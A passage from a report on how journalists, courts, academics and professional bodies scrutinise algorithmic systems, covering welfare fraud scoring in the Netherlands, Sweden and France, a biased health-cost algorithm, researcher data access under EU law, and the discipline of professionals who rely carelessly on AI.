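In this second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 in the real data, but when the reporters changed nothing else, having one child raised the likelihood of being in that group by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap seems to come from other traits that parents share, such as their relationship history. When the reporters combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as someone with the opposite characteristics to be flagged.

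The documents also revealed more basic faults. Age was the most important variable, and being young raised the score, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found at least one breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, so if the city meant that the model found 50% more breaches per check, its rate would have been about 32%. More than two-thirds of the people it selected would then have broken no rules.

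But Lighthouse Reports did not learn which people in the data had broken the rules. It could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether the model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, about two years before Lighthouse Reports and Wired published their investigation. Rainforest Journalism Fund, which published a version of the story, attributes the suspension to criticism from government-backed auditors. The journalists therefore did not stop the model, but they gave the public a far more detailed account of it than the city had. Rotterdam said it was designing a replacement but declined to share details.

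Investigators can sometimes rebuild a system without obtaining a trained model. More than 100 Dutch municipalities used the *fraudescorekaart*, a cruder tool made up of a spreadsheet and script that calculated fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* explains that reporters obtained the tool and reconstructed its calculations. They also built an interactive version that anyone can try.

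### Testing Sweden's model from its results

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency scored parents who claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child, and investigated those with the highest scores. It rejected Lighthouse Reports' first information request in October 2021 and nearly all of the dozens that followed. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, reporters tested the agency by asking for figures it had already printed in its annual reports, and the agency replied that they were confidential.

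The reporters then found that ISF, the independent body that supervises the agency, had criticised the model in a 2018 report. They asked ISF for the data behind the report, and ISF released the dataset that the agency had refused to give them. It covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017 and recorded whether each had made a mistake on their application. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

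The random group made it possible to estimate how often different kinds of people made mistakes. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among applicants who had made no mistake, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be wrongly flagged, and people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as people with a Swedish background. The agency investigated only about 6,000 of the 977,730 applications, so the risk for any one applicant was small in every group.

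The results partly depend on the definition of fairness. *Predictive parity* compares how often the model's flags are correct for different groups. Flags were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background. An agency that cared only about finding mistakes could cite that figure in its defence. The evidence about women is harder to dismiss, because the model selected them more often, wrongly flagged them more often and was slightly less likely to be correct when it flagged them.

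Lighthouse Reports found that the model would have passed the fairness test the agency had written. The test first compares each group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample, and most groups pass unless their share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. According to Lighthouse Reports, a model could pass while selecting nearly four times as many women as men.

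The reporters also examined the agency's claim that the benefit lost SEK 800 million (€69 million) a year to deliberate fraud. Officials had checked a random sample of applications and counted two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without asking whether the parent had meant to cheat. Under this rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraudulent. With a four-day threshold, the share fell to just over 6%. The weakness of the estimate matters because the agency had used the danger of fraud to justify both the model and the secrecy around it.

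Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published the findings in November 2024. The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that being selected for investigation was no disadvantage because a human investigator made the final decision. However, an investigation could delay payments.

In June 2025 IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened an inquiry. The welfare agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to the welfare agency's decision to stop, but doesn't prove it. The agency gave other reasons in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*,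 saying that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act and that employers now sent it data on absences. *Omvärldsbevakning Februari 2026* (2026), a bulletin from Sweden's eHealth agency, E-hälsomyndigheten, reported that IMY would examine the use of AI across the public sector.

### Publishing the evidence

Before publishing, Lighthouse Reports presented its findings to the agencies and asked outside academics to review its methods. It published a technical account of each investigation alongside the news stories, and posted code online so that others could repeat the calculations. In Sweden it could post the data too. Rotterdam had released its records by mistake and asked Lighthouse Reports to delete them. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication. European data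 protection law has exemptions for journalism. A small campaign group might not have been able to pay for the same advice, and investigators also risk being sued over what they publish.

The technical account is for readers such as statisticians, who need to know how the reporters built the groups they compared. The news stories are for readers such as a parent whose benefit stopped, who needs to know that a score may have been the reason, and perhaps which office to write to.

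### Going to court

Courts can order an agency to stop using a model, sometimes without anyone outside the agency having seen it. Dutch campaigners had no working copy of SyRI, the government's system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, when they sued the state. Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* lists human rights and privacy groups, a trade union and two well-known authors among the claimants. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, also sent the court a brief that warned of the risks to poor people.

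The claimants challenged the legislation behind SyRI. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court weighed the government's interest in fighting fraud against the right to private life, and held that the law failed to meet the convention's requirements. The state had kept the risk model secret, so outsiders could not test the system and the judges could not check the state's description of how it worked. This secrecy became part of the case against SyRI. According to *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*, a case summary by ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI.

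The ruling struck down the legal basis for one system, but other Dutch agencies continued to use risk scoring. In 2023 journalists investigated how the national education agency chose which students to check for misuse of a grant for those living away from their parents, and later research found its algorithm discriminatory. The foreign ministry was still using a risk profile for short-stay visa applications in 2026.

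Investigators in the French case had far more evidence about the system itself. The family benefits fund, CNAF, scores recipients to decide whom to check. Every month it analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained source code for earlier versions of the scoring system and worked out which characteristics raised the score. These included low income, unemployment, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood and working while receiving a disability benefit.

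In October 2024 the group and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it was discriminatory and broke data protection law. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the national ombudsman supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court, and that the claimants obtained a 2025 internal study in which CNAF acknowledged the discriminatory effects. By January 2026 the coalition had grown to 25 organisations, including trade unions and groups of affected people. The court told the coalition that the written stage would close at the end of that month, and its members expected a hearing in the spring.

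CNAF changed the system while the case was under way. On 15 January 2026 it published the source code of a new model, which had replaced its 2018 model. Five days later, according to a pleading by La Quadrature du Net, CNAF told the court that the code of its current system should stay secret. The claimants still did not have the code of the 2018 model, which was in use when CNAF made the decision they were challenging. La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked for that code on 28 January and had received no reply when it filed its next observations.

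The fund says the new model is more transparent, and has set up an ethics committee that includes claimants' associations and outside experts. In April 2026 Cnaf reported detecting €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before. That total covers all 29.2 million checks by its local offices, so it does not show how much the scoring contributed.

In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) opened another case, this time over the rules that let the police and benefits offices exchange information. It says thousands of benefit checks a year start with a request from the police. This part of the system would not show up in any analysis of the scoring code.

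### When the target is a company

Freedom of information laws generally do not cover private companies, but anyone can buy or sign up for a consumer product and test it. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend*, a test of ChatGPT. Researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The group also collected 1,200 responses to 60 harmful prompts and judged that 53% of the responses contained harmful content.

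The group could run its test without waiting two years for a reply to a records request. But it chose the prompts and decided what counted as harmful, so the 53% figure applies only to the answers to those prompts, not to a typical teenager's experience. Only OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has records of what young people ask and what they are told. The company can also change the product at any time, so the same test a month later might be run on a different model.

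Even governments can struggle to get such records. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. She had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT months earlier, and OpenAI had banned her account without telling the police. In *AI Governance* (2026), an interview published by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, the researcher Caio Machado says that OpenAI gave her chat logs to the federal police after a legal request, but the provincial government had to sue to get them.

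OpenAI now says that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Machado points out that this figure does not show how many threats the company missed or how many people it wrongly reported. mySociety found the same lack of context in government disclosures, but with OpenAI, campaigners have no information law they can use to ask follow-up questions.

Public records laws can still help when a company sells to the state. Flock Safety runs licence plate readers in more than 6,000 American communities. ICAAD describes how journalists used local police search logs to show that officers were running searches for federal immigration authorities. Records from one Illinois department led them to more than 4,000 such searches.

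### Staff, time and contact with the people affected

These investigations take more time and skill than most organisations have. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the Swedish investigation took three years, hundreds of emails and two attempts in court, and eight academics helped with the analysis. Ten outside experts gave their time to review the Rotterdam work. A local advice charity may have better evidence of harm in its case files, but it probably has nobody who can run a statistical model or spend years appealing against refusals.

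Newsrooms also find it hard to keep monitoring a system after publishing a story. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so a finding about one year's model may not hold for the next. Only 70% of the variables from 2017–18 were still in the version that Lighthouse Reports tested. ICAAD argues that funders should treat this work as essential infrastructure, though it seeks such funding itself and would benefit.

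Working more closely with frontline groups would help technical investigators choose what to test. Lighthouse Reports interviewed more than a dozen people who had been investigated for fraud in Rotterdam, and used their accounts to design the profiles it ran through the model. Without those interviews, it would have had to choose from an enormous number of combinations of the model's 315 variables.

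Frontline groups also work where formal oversight is weak. Forus' *The Illusion of Governance* (2026) describes local organisations in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo that record grievances from displaced people who have been refused aid, sometimes after problems with registration or identity checks. These records show that people were excluded, but showing whether software was the cause would require access to the systems. Participants in the mySociety roundtable worried about asking too much of people who are already vulnerable. They thought that affected communities should help shape oversight, but that public bodies should have to show that their systems are safe and fair.

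### Do campaigners choose their targets selectively?

Campaigners do not pick systems at random. La Quadrature du Net wants a ban on CNAF's scoring, so readers have good reason to ask whether it looked as hard for evidence in the model's favour as for evidence against it. Journalists may also prefer systems that make a striking story.

Access also skews which systems journalists investigate. Lighthouse Reports centred its series on Rotterdam because the city released more information than any of the dozens of others it contacted, not because its model was especially unusual. Rotterdam became an international example of a discriminatory algorithm partly because it was open, while cities that refused to answer avoided the attention. Officials elsewhere could reasonably conclude that refusing such requests is safer.

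A biased choice of target does not make an investigation's calculations wrong, and the usual reply to concerns about bias is that other people can check the evidence. That reply is fairly strong in these cases. ISF had found unequal treatment in the Swedish data six years before the journalists did, Rotterdam's own tests agreed with the journalists' results, and CNAF's internal study supported part of the campaigners' claim. Some evidence is harder to check. La Quadrature du Net's account of how benefits inspectors telephone their police contacts relies partly on the word of one former inspector, which readers cannot test as they could rerun a calculation.

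Published investigations are good evidence about the systems they cover, but they cannot show what share of welfare algorithms discriminate. Estimating that would require a sample of systems chosen without regard to how bad or how accessible they looked, and public bodies would have to open all of them to testing. Public bodies could also answer a charge against a single system by releasing evidence that campaigners left out. The Swedish agency had carried out more recent fairness evaluations of its model but refused to disclose them.

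## What can universities check, and what limits them?

Academics helped Lighthouse Reports with its Swedish investigation, and university researchers also run their own investigations of AI systems. They usually describe their methods in enough detail for others to reuse them, and journals ask other specialists to look for mistakes before accepting a paper. A professor with tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only on narrow grounds, can criticise a company at less personal risk than the company's staff can. Universities also train many of the people regulators, newsrooms and testing organisations later hire.

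Not everyone at a university has the same protection. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 6,683 computing faculty in the United States and Canada in 2024–25. Nearly two-thirds were in posts that carry tenure or can lead to it. The others and the doctoral students who do much of the daily work depend on contracts or grants that run out.

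### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The seller was Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

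The researchers got their data from a large academic hospital that used the algorithm. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015 and linked each person's score to insurance claims, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race. To find out whether it still treated Black and White patients differently, the researchers checked its *calibration*, that is, whether patients in the two groups with the same score went on to have the same average outcome. Calibration holds if E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, White), where R is the score and Y is the outcome.

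The algorithm looked almost unbiased when the outcome was the cost of a patient's care, but it failed the test when the outcome was health. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

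The developer had trained the algorithm to predict next year's medical spending from this year's insurance claims, assuming the most expensive patients would be the sickest. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including trouble getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in doctors, though they did not measure how much each contributed.

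To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase is probably larger than any real algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a hospital cannot know in advance.

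A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's records and changed only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was still fairly good at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

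Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. This is evidence against the Swedish welfare agency's defence that a human makes the final decision.

The team contacted the company that made the algorithm only after finishing the analysis. The company then repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version.

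### Why the hospital mattered

Obermeyer and colleagues point out that most widely used algorithms are proprietary, so outside researchers can often document a disparity but only guess at its cause. The hospital in their study gave them the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, as well as data on what later happened to the patients. Lighthouse Reports had no outcome data for Rotterdam.

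Other researchers could also approach a developer's customer, such as an employer or a city, instead of the developer. But the customer must have kept the records, have a contract that allows it to share them, and accept that the results may show it has been treating people unfairly. A hospital that feared a lawsuit could have refused, and the researchers could not have compelled it to share its records.

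Privacy rules prevented the team from publishing the patients' records. They released their code and a dataset of synthetic records that resemble the real ones. Anyone can reuse the method, but checking the findings requires access to real patient data.

### Computing power

The hospital study needed good records but little computing power. Research on the most capable general-purpose models can need far more. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers.

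Companies now build almost all the leading AI models. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from a university. Developers released 80 of the year's 95 notable models without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims.

On these figures, universities cannot compete at building large models, but auditing a model often takes much less computing power. Four GPUs are more than enough to test a welfare fraud score, and a researcher who questions a commercial chatbot mostly uses the company's computers. But to find out whether some of the training data caused a harmful behaviour, she may have to retrain a large model without that data, and four GPUs will not be enough. She would also need access to the training data, which the developer may keep secret.

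Research on computing power and academic influence has produced mixed results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found only a modest link between an institution's number of GPUs and citations of its papers. The link was stronger for total processing speed, where companies dominate. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that language-processing papers with industry involvement reported more computing capacity, but that this capacity did not guarantee influence. Even in 2025, only about 49% of the papers it examined reported both the type and number of GPUs. Citations are also a poor measure of oversight, because an audit that leads a hospital to change its software may attract few of them.

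### The National AI Research Resource

Governments can reduce the gap by sharing computers. The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, has run as a pilot since January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing power, data and AI models in its first two and a half years.

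In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award pays for coordination, a national portal, training and user support, but most of the computing has to come from other federal, academic and private providers.

The NSF says the pilot has more than 25 private-sector partners, including major technology companies. Their contributions give academics resources they could not otherwise afford, but a researcher may test a company's model on computers the company donated. The risk is smaller if the public scheme decides who gets the computing time and the donor has no say over the research.

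An older NSF programme, ACCESS, lets researchers in many fields apply for time on shared computers, and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its current award ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of these national resources between 2014 and 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Free access to computers is of limited use to a small college if nobody there has the time or skills to apply for it and run the experiments.

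### Researchers who leave for companies

Universities also lose some of the people who could do this work. *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025) cites a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues that traced the careers of more than 60,000 computer scientists and found that 8% had moved from universities to companies. These moves had increased sharply in the previous decade, especially among frequently cited researchers in machine learning.

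More recent figures on new graduates are better for universities. Stanford HAI reports that the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took industry jobs fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. The number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, while the number joining companies barely changed, from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

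The figures weaken that idea but do not disprove it, because they cover only people who have just finished a doctorate. A university that hires two new graduates but loses the professor who would have supervised them may be less able to run a difficult audit. Companies still hire twice as many new graduates as universities do.

### Slow papers and fast releases

Obermeyer and colleagues submitted their paper in March 2019, and *Science* accepted it in October. By then the newest patient records were almost four years old. The delay did limited harm because the flaw was in what the algorithm was built to predict, and much of the industry was building algorithms to predict the same thing.

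A finding about one version of a chatbot goes out of date quickly. In the survey reported in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, the median project took 123 days. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, or about one every 19 days, so it would have released about six during a project of that length. Peer review would add months to the delay.

Researchers can release results sooner by posting a paper online before review, but other specialists won't have checked them. They can also publish a test that anyone can run on the next model. Universities probably have the greatest advantage here, because a good test remains useful after its first results are obsolete.

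### Public money for research

American public research funding has become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that the NSF's total research funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the share of proposals funded dropped from 26% to 19%. More of the money went to a small number of large projects.

Spending is also uneven between universities. In a survey of American computing departments that award PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. Allen and Taufer also describe a $293 million federal programme for AI in science that gave applicants about six weeks before its first deadline. Universities with permanent grant-writing staff can meet such a deadline more easily than a lecturer with a full teaching load can.

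This probably hurts oversight more than one would expect from the budget total. An audit of a county's child welfare software is a small project with no obvious commercial use, and national AI programmes were not designed for such projects. Nobody appears to count how many audits never start for lack of a grant, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### Who can use Article 40

A right to data would help researchers who cannot find a hospital willing to share it. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) creates such a right, but it covers only data from very large online platforms and search engines. These have at least 45 million users in the EU and include TikTok, X, Temu and Google Search.

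The article gives researchers two routes to data. The first lets academics and researchers at non-profit organisations ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of people who shared them. In its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán tells researchers to consider whether public data would be enough before asking for more.

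The second route gives "vetted researchers" access to internal data, under stricter conditions. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. The project must examine a systemic risk in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections or children, or test what a platform does to reduce such a risk. The European Commission (2025) adds that researchers must promise to publish their results free of charge. A newspaper or campaign group will usually fail the requirement to belong to a research organisation unless it works with a university.

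Researchers apply for platform data through a central online portal. The application goes to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the EU's Digital Services Act. Researchers can apply in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform is based decides. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. If the coordinator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it does not hold the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

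Platforms also have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, because researchers cannot easily ask for records they do not know exist. A platform can suggest how to provide access, for example through a secure computer system instead of a download, but the European Union's detailed rules leave the final choice to the coordinator, so the platform cannot impose impractical conditions on its own.

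### How access has worked so far

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. The topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had obtained access in the first seven months, but that the process was improving.

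Seven months is almost a fifth of a three-year doctorate, so a student who planned a thesis around this data would have taken a serious risk. It is too early to call the system a failure, because the first applications to any new scheme take longer. But the small number of applications suggests that few researchers were ready to use it, or that many were waiting to see how other applicants fared.

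The Commission has done more to enforce the rules on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. It has also accepted commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress and opened cases against other companies. These cases show that refusing researchers can be expensive, but not how platforms will respond when a coordinator orders them to hand over internal records.

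### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act gives researchers no similar right. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared the two laws and found that the AI Act does not let academics or civil society groups demand data or access to a model. Both groups depend on what a company or agency agrees to provide, which is sometimes only documentation.

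Suppose a university researcher wants to study a system that recommends videos to teenagers and another that ranks job applicants. If the video platform is large enough, she can apply for its internal data under the DSA. To study the hiring tool, she has to ask its maker or an employer for help, even though the tool may determine who gets an interview. Article 77 of the AI Act would not help her directly, because the right to request documents under it belongs to equality bodies and similar institutions. She could advise one of them or join the Commission's scientific panel, but she would then work on that body's priorities and under its confidentiality rules.

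Some AI products may fall under both laws. Because ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, researchers should in principle be able to request internal data about the designated service. That data could help them measure how often young users receive harmful advice, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test could not show.

Hartmann and colleagues want the AI Act to provide access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems, and want journalists and campaign groups to have more access under the DSA. Developers could reasonably object that every additional person with access increases the risk of leaks. The DSA addresses this risk by requiring researchers to be vetted and controlling how they use the data. Lawmakers could apply similar checks to researchers studying a hiring tool, but this would cause the same delays that DSA applicants have faced.

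### Do company ties bias academic work?

Without a legal right to access, many academics turn to companies for data, computing power and money. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences written jointly by academics and companies was flat from 2010 to 2017 and then rose until about 2020 or 2021. Joint papers are less common in AI research as a whole. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) describes a dataset with about 72,000 purely academic papers, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 from companies alone, so about 5% were joint. Neither count includes academics who take company grants but publish without a company co-author.

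Companies also have far more money to offer. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, about as much as Google spent on its AI laboratory DeepMind alone.

Critics argue that this dependence biases research, and they have better evidence that it affects which questions researchers study than that it affects their answers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites signs that company priorities have already shifted the focus of AI safety research, because work with no clear commercial value struggles to compete for support. Peer reviewers can find errors in a paper, but they cannot correct this kind of bias because they never see the studies that researchers decided not to propose for fear of upsetting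 a sponsor.

Defenders of collaboration reply that companies hold the systems and the data, so academics who refuse to work with them may learn very little. Obermeyer and colleagues' study partly supports this. The manufacturer's data showed that the bias extended well beyond one hospital, and its engineers could change the product. But the researchers had already finished their analysis. They had taken no money from the company and signed no confidentiality agreement, so it could not have stopped them from publishing.

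Their experience suggests that the terms and timing of a collaboration matter more than whether there is one. A company that supplies the only data, chooses the question and can veto the paper has far more influence than one that learns of the results when the analysis is complete. But few researchers can insist on the better terms, because few have a hospital willing to give them the records first.

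## What can professional bodies do that others cannot?

A professional body can take away a doctor's right to practise for relying carelessly on AI, whereas a researcher can only publish evidence of the carelessness. Professional bodies set the rules for entry, conduct and discipline in an occupation, although in some fields a regulator created by law holds part of this power. Medical, legal and accountancy bodies already apply their rules to members who use AI. The British government and several groups of researchers also want to make AI auditing a profession, with its own qualifications and code of conduct.

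### Doctors, lawyers and accountants who use AI

Many of the clearest cases come from law, because anyone can look up whether a judgment exists. Lawyers in England and Wales must not mislead the court. In June 2025 the High Court dealt with two breaches together, in Ayinde and Al-Haroun. In the first, a barrister had cited five judgments that did not exist. In the second, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI, and filed papers in which 18 of the 45 cited cases were fictitious. The court did not establish where the barrister's false cases came from, because citing them was improper either way. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also warned that penalties could range from public criticism to contempt proceedings, and that heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to do more than circulate guidance.

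In August 2025 the Victorian Legal Services Board, an Australian regulator, restricted the practising certificate of a solicitor who had given a family court a list of invented cases. He can no longer run his own firm or handle clients' money, and must work under supervision for two years.

The General Medical Council holds British doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI, and its rules require them to work within the limits of their competence. A tribunal can put conditions on a doctor's registration, suspend it or strike the doctor off. The Professional Standards Authority oversees the bodies that regulate and register health and care workers in the UK. In a joint statement in September, it and 38 of these bodies committed to developing shared principles for the safe, ethical and effective use of AI (PSA, 2026). Until those principles exist, a tribunal has to apply general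 duties to situations they may not have been written for.

Accountants have a more specific rule. Since December 2024, their international code of ethics has required them to decide whether a technology's output is suitable for its purpose before they use it. ICAEW, the main professional body in England and Wales, adopted the change in July 2025 and can fine or expel members who break its code. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, published guidance on AI in June 2025. It also found that the six largest audit firms generally did not measure whether their automated tools made audits better or worse.

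Employers sometimes act before professional bodies do. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in an internal course about AI, a case that became public in February 2026. Unlike an employer's fine, expulsion from a profession usually follows someone to the next job.

Expulsion matters most where the law reserves the work for members. A doctor who has been struck off cannot lawfully practise as a doctor in the UK. An expelled chartered accountant loses the title and the right to sign company audits, but can still prepare a shop's accounts, because British law lets anyone call themselves an accountant.

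### What a licence covers

Product rules usually depend on what the maker intends the product to do. Suppose a family doctor types a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot not sold for medical use. Medical device law may not cover the chatbot, but the doctor's professional duties still apply. The medical profession's regulator can ask whether the doctor checked the answer, protected the patient's privacy and had the skill to spot a mistake. It can ask the same questions if the doctor switches to another chatbot, so its rules do not need updating for each new release.

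A licence can also help an employee resist a bad instruction. A doctor whose hospital wants her to follow a risk score without question can reply that she might lose her registration if she did. This is probably easier for a senior consultant than for a trainee who needs a reference.

But this power does not extend to the company that made the tool. The board could restrict the Australian solicitor, but it had no authority over the company whose law-firm software included the AI feature he had used. Most of the engineers who build AI systems need no licence, so no professional body can stop them working. Product regulators, such as the UK's medicines and medical devices agency (MHRA), oversee suppliers. In October ministers accepted in full a commission's recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare, according to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*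 (2026).

Discipline also works case by case, so it is poor at finding patterns. No single patient's file would have revealed the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in a health algorithm's scores. A tribunal examining one doctor's decision might have concluded that the doctor had reasonably followed the score. In other cases, it might punish a doctor for a fault the supplier had built into the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

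### AI auditing before it had standards

In most countries, anyone can offer to audit an AI system. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues published the first broad survey of the people doing this work. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations, received 152 responses and interviewed 10 leading figures. Only 56 of the respondents had personally taken part in an audit. Ninety respondents were in the United States, and just one each was in Africa, Asia and South America.

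The auditors had few shared methods. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most had built their own. One company's head of internal audit said there were "literally no standards". When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and four linked to results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients kept them from sharing.

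Yet few respondents wanted formal accreditation. Although 95% thought the law should require audits, 75 people ranked accreditation of auditors last among 13 possible reforms. Some may have opposed it because they didn't want to take an exam themselves. But Costanza-Chock and colleagues also saw good reasons for caution, and recommended only that policymakers consider accreditation. The survey is more than four years old and predates most of the current generation of AI models, so it is better evidence of how the field began than of how auditors work today.

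### The parts of a profession

*AI assurance* is the trade of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems for people who need to rely on them. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines how it might become a profession. The report draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, held between November 2024 and February 2025. That is too few to measure opinion across the field, and many of them had a stake in the outcome. Several thought their own organisation should set the standards or award the certificates.

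The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance team has to know how to test systems and interpret the statistics, how to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and how organisations manage risk. They doubted that one person could master all of this. They disagreed about basic terms. People with experience in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a formal check against set rules, while others used it loosely because clients understood it.

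Groves and colleagues describe several things that professions usually have. AI auditing has some of them, but its weakest point is discipline.

| Part of a profession | In established professions | In AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A common core that every entrant must learn | Separate courses from bodies such as BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors |
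| Certification | Proof of competence, which the law may require | Several voluntary certificates |
| Continuing education | Regular study or renewal; toxicologists on the UK register renew every five years | Some certificates require it, but there is no rule for the whole field |
| Code of conduct | Rules that bind every member | Codes from individual organisations, and a voluntary British code in preparation |
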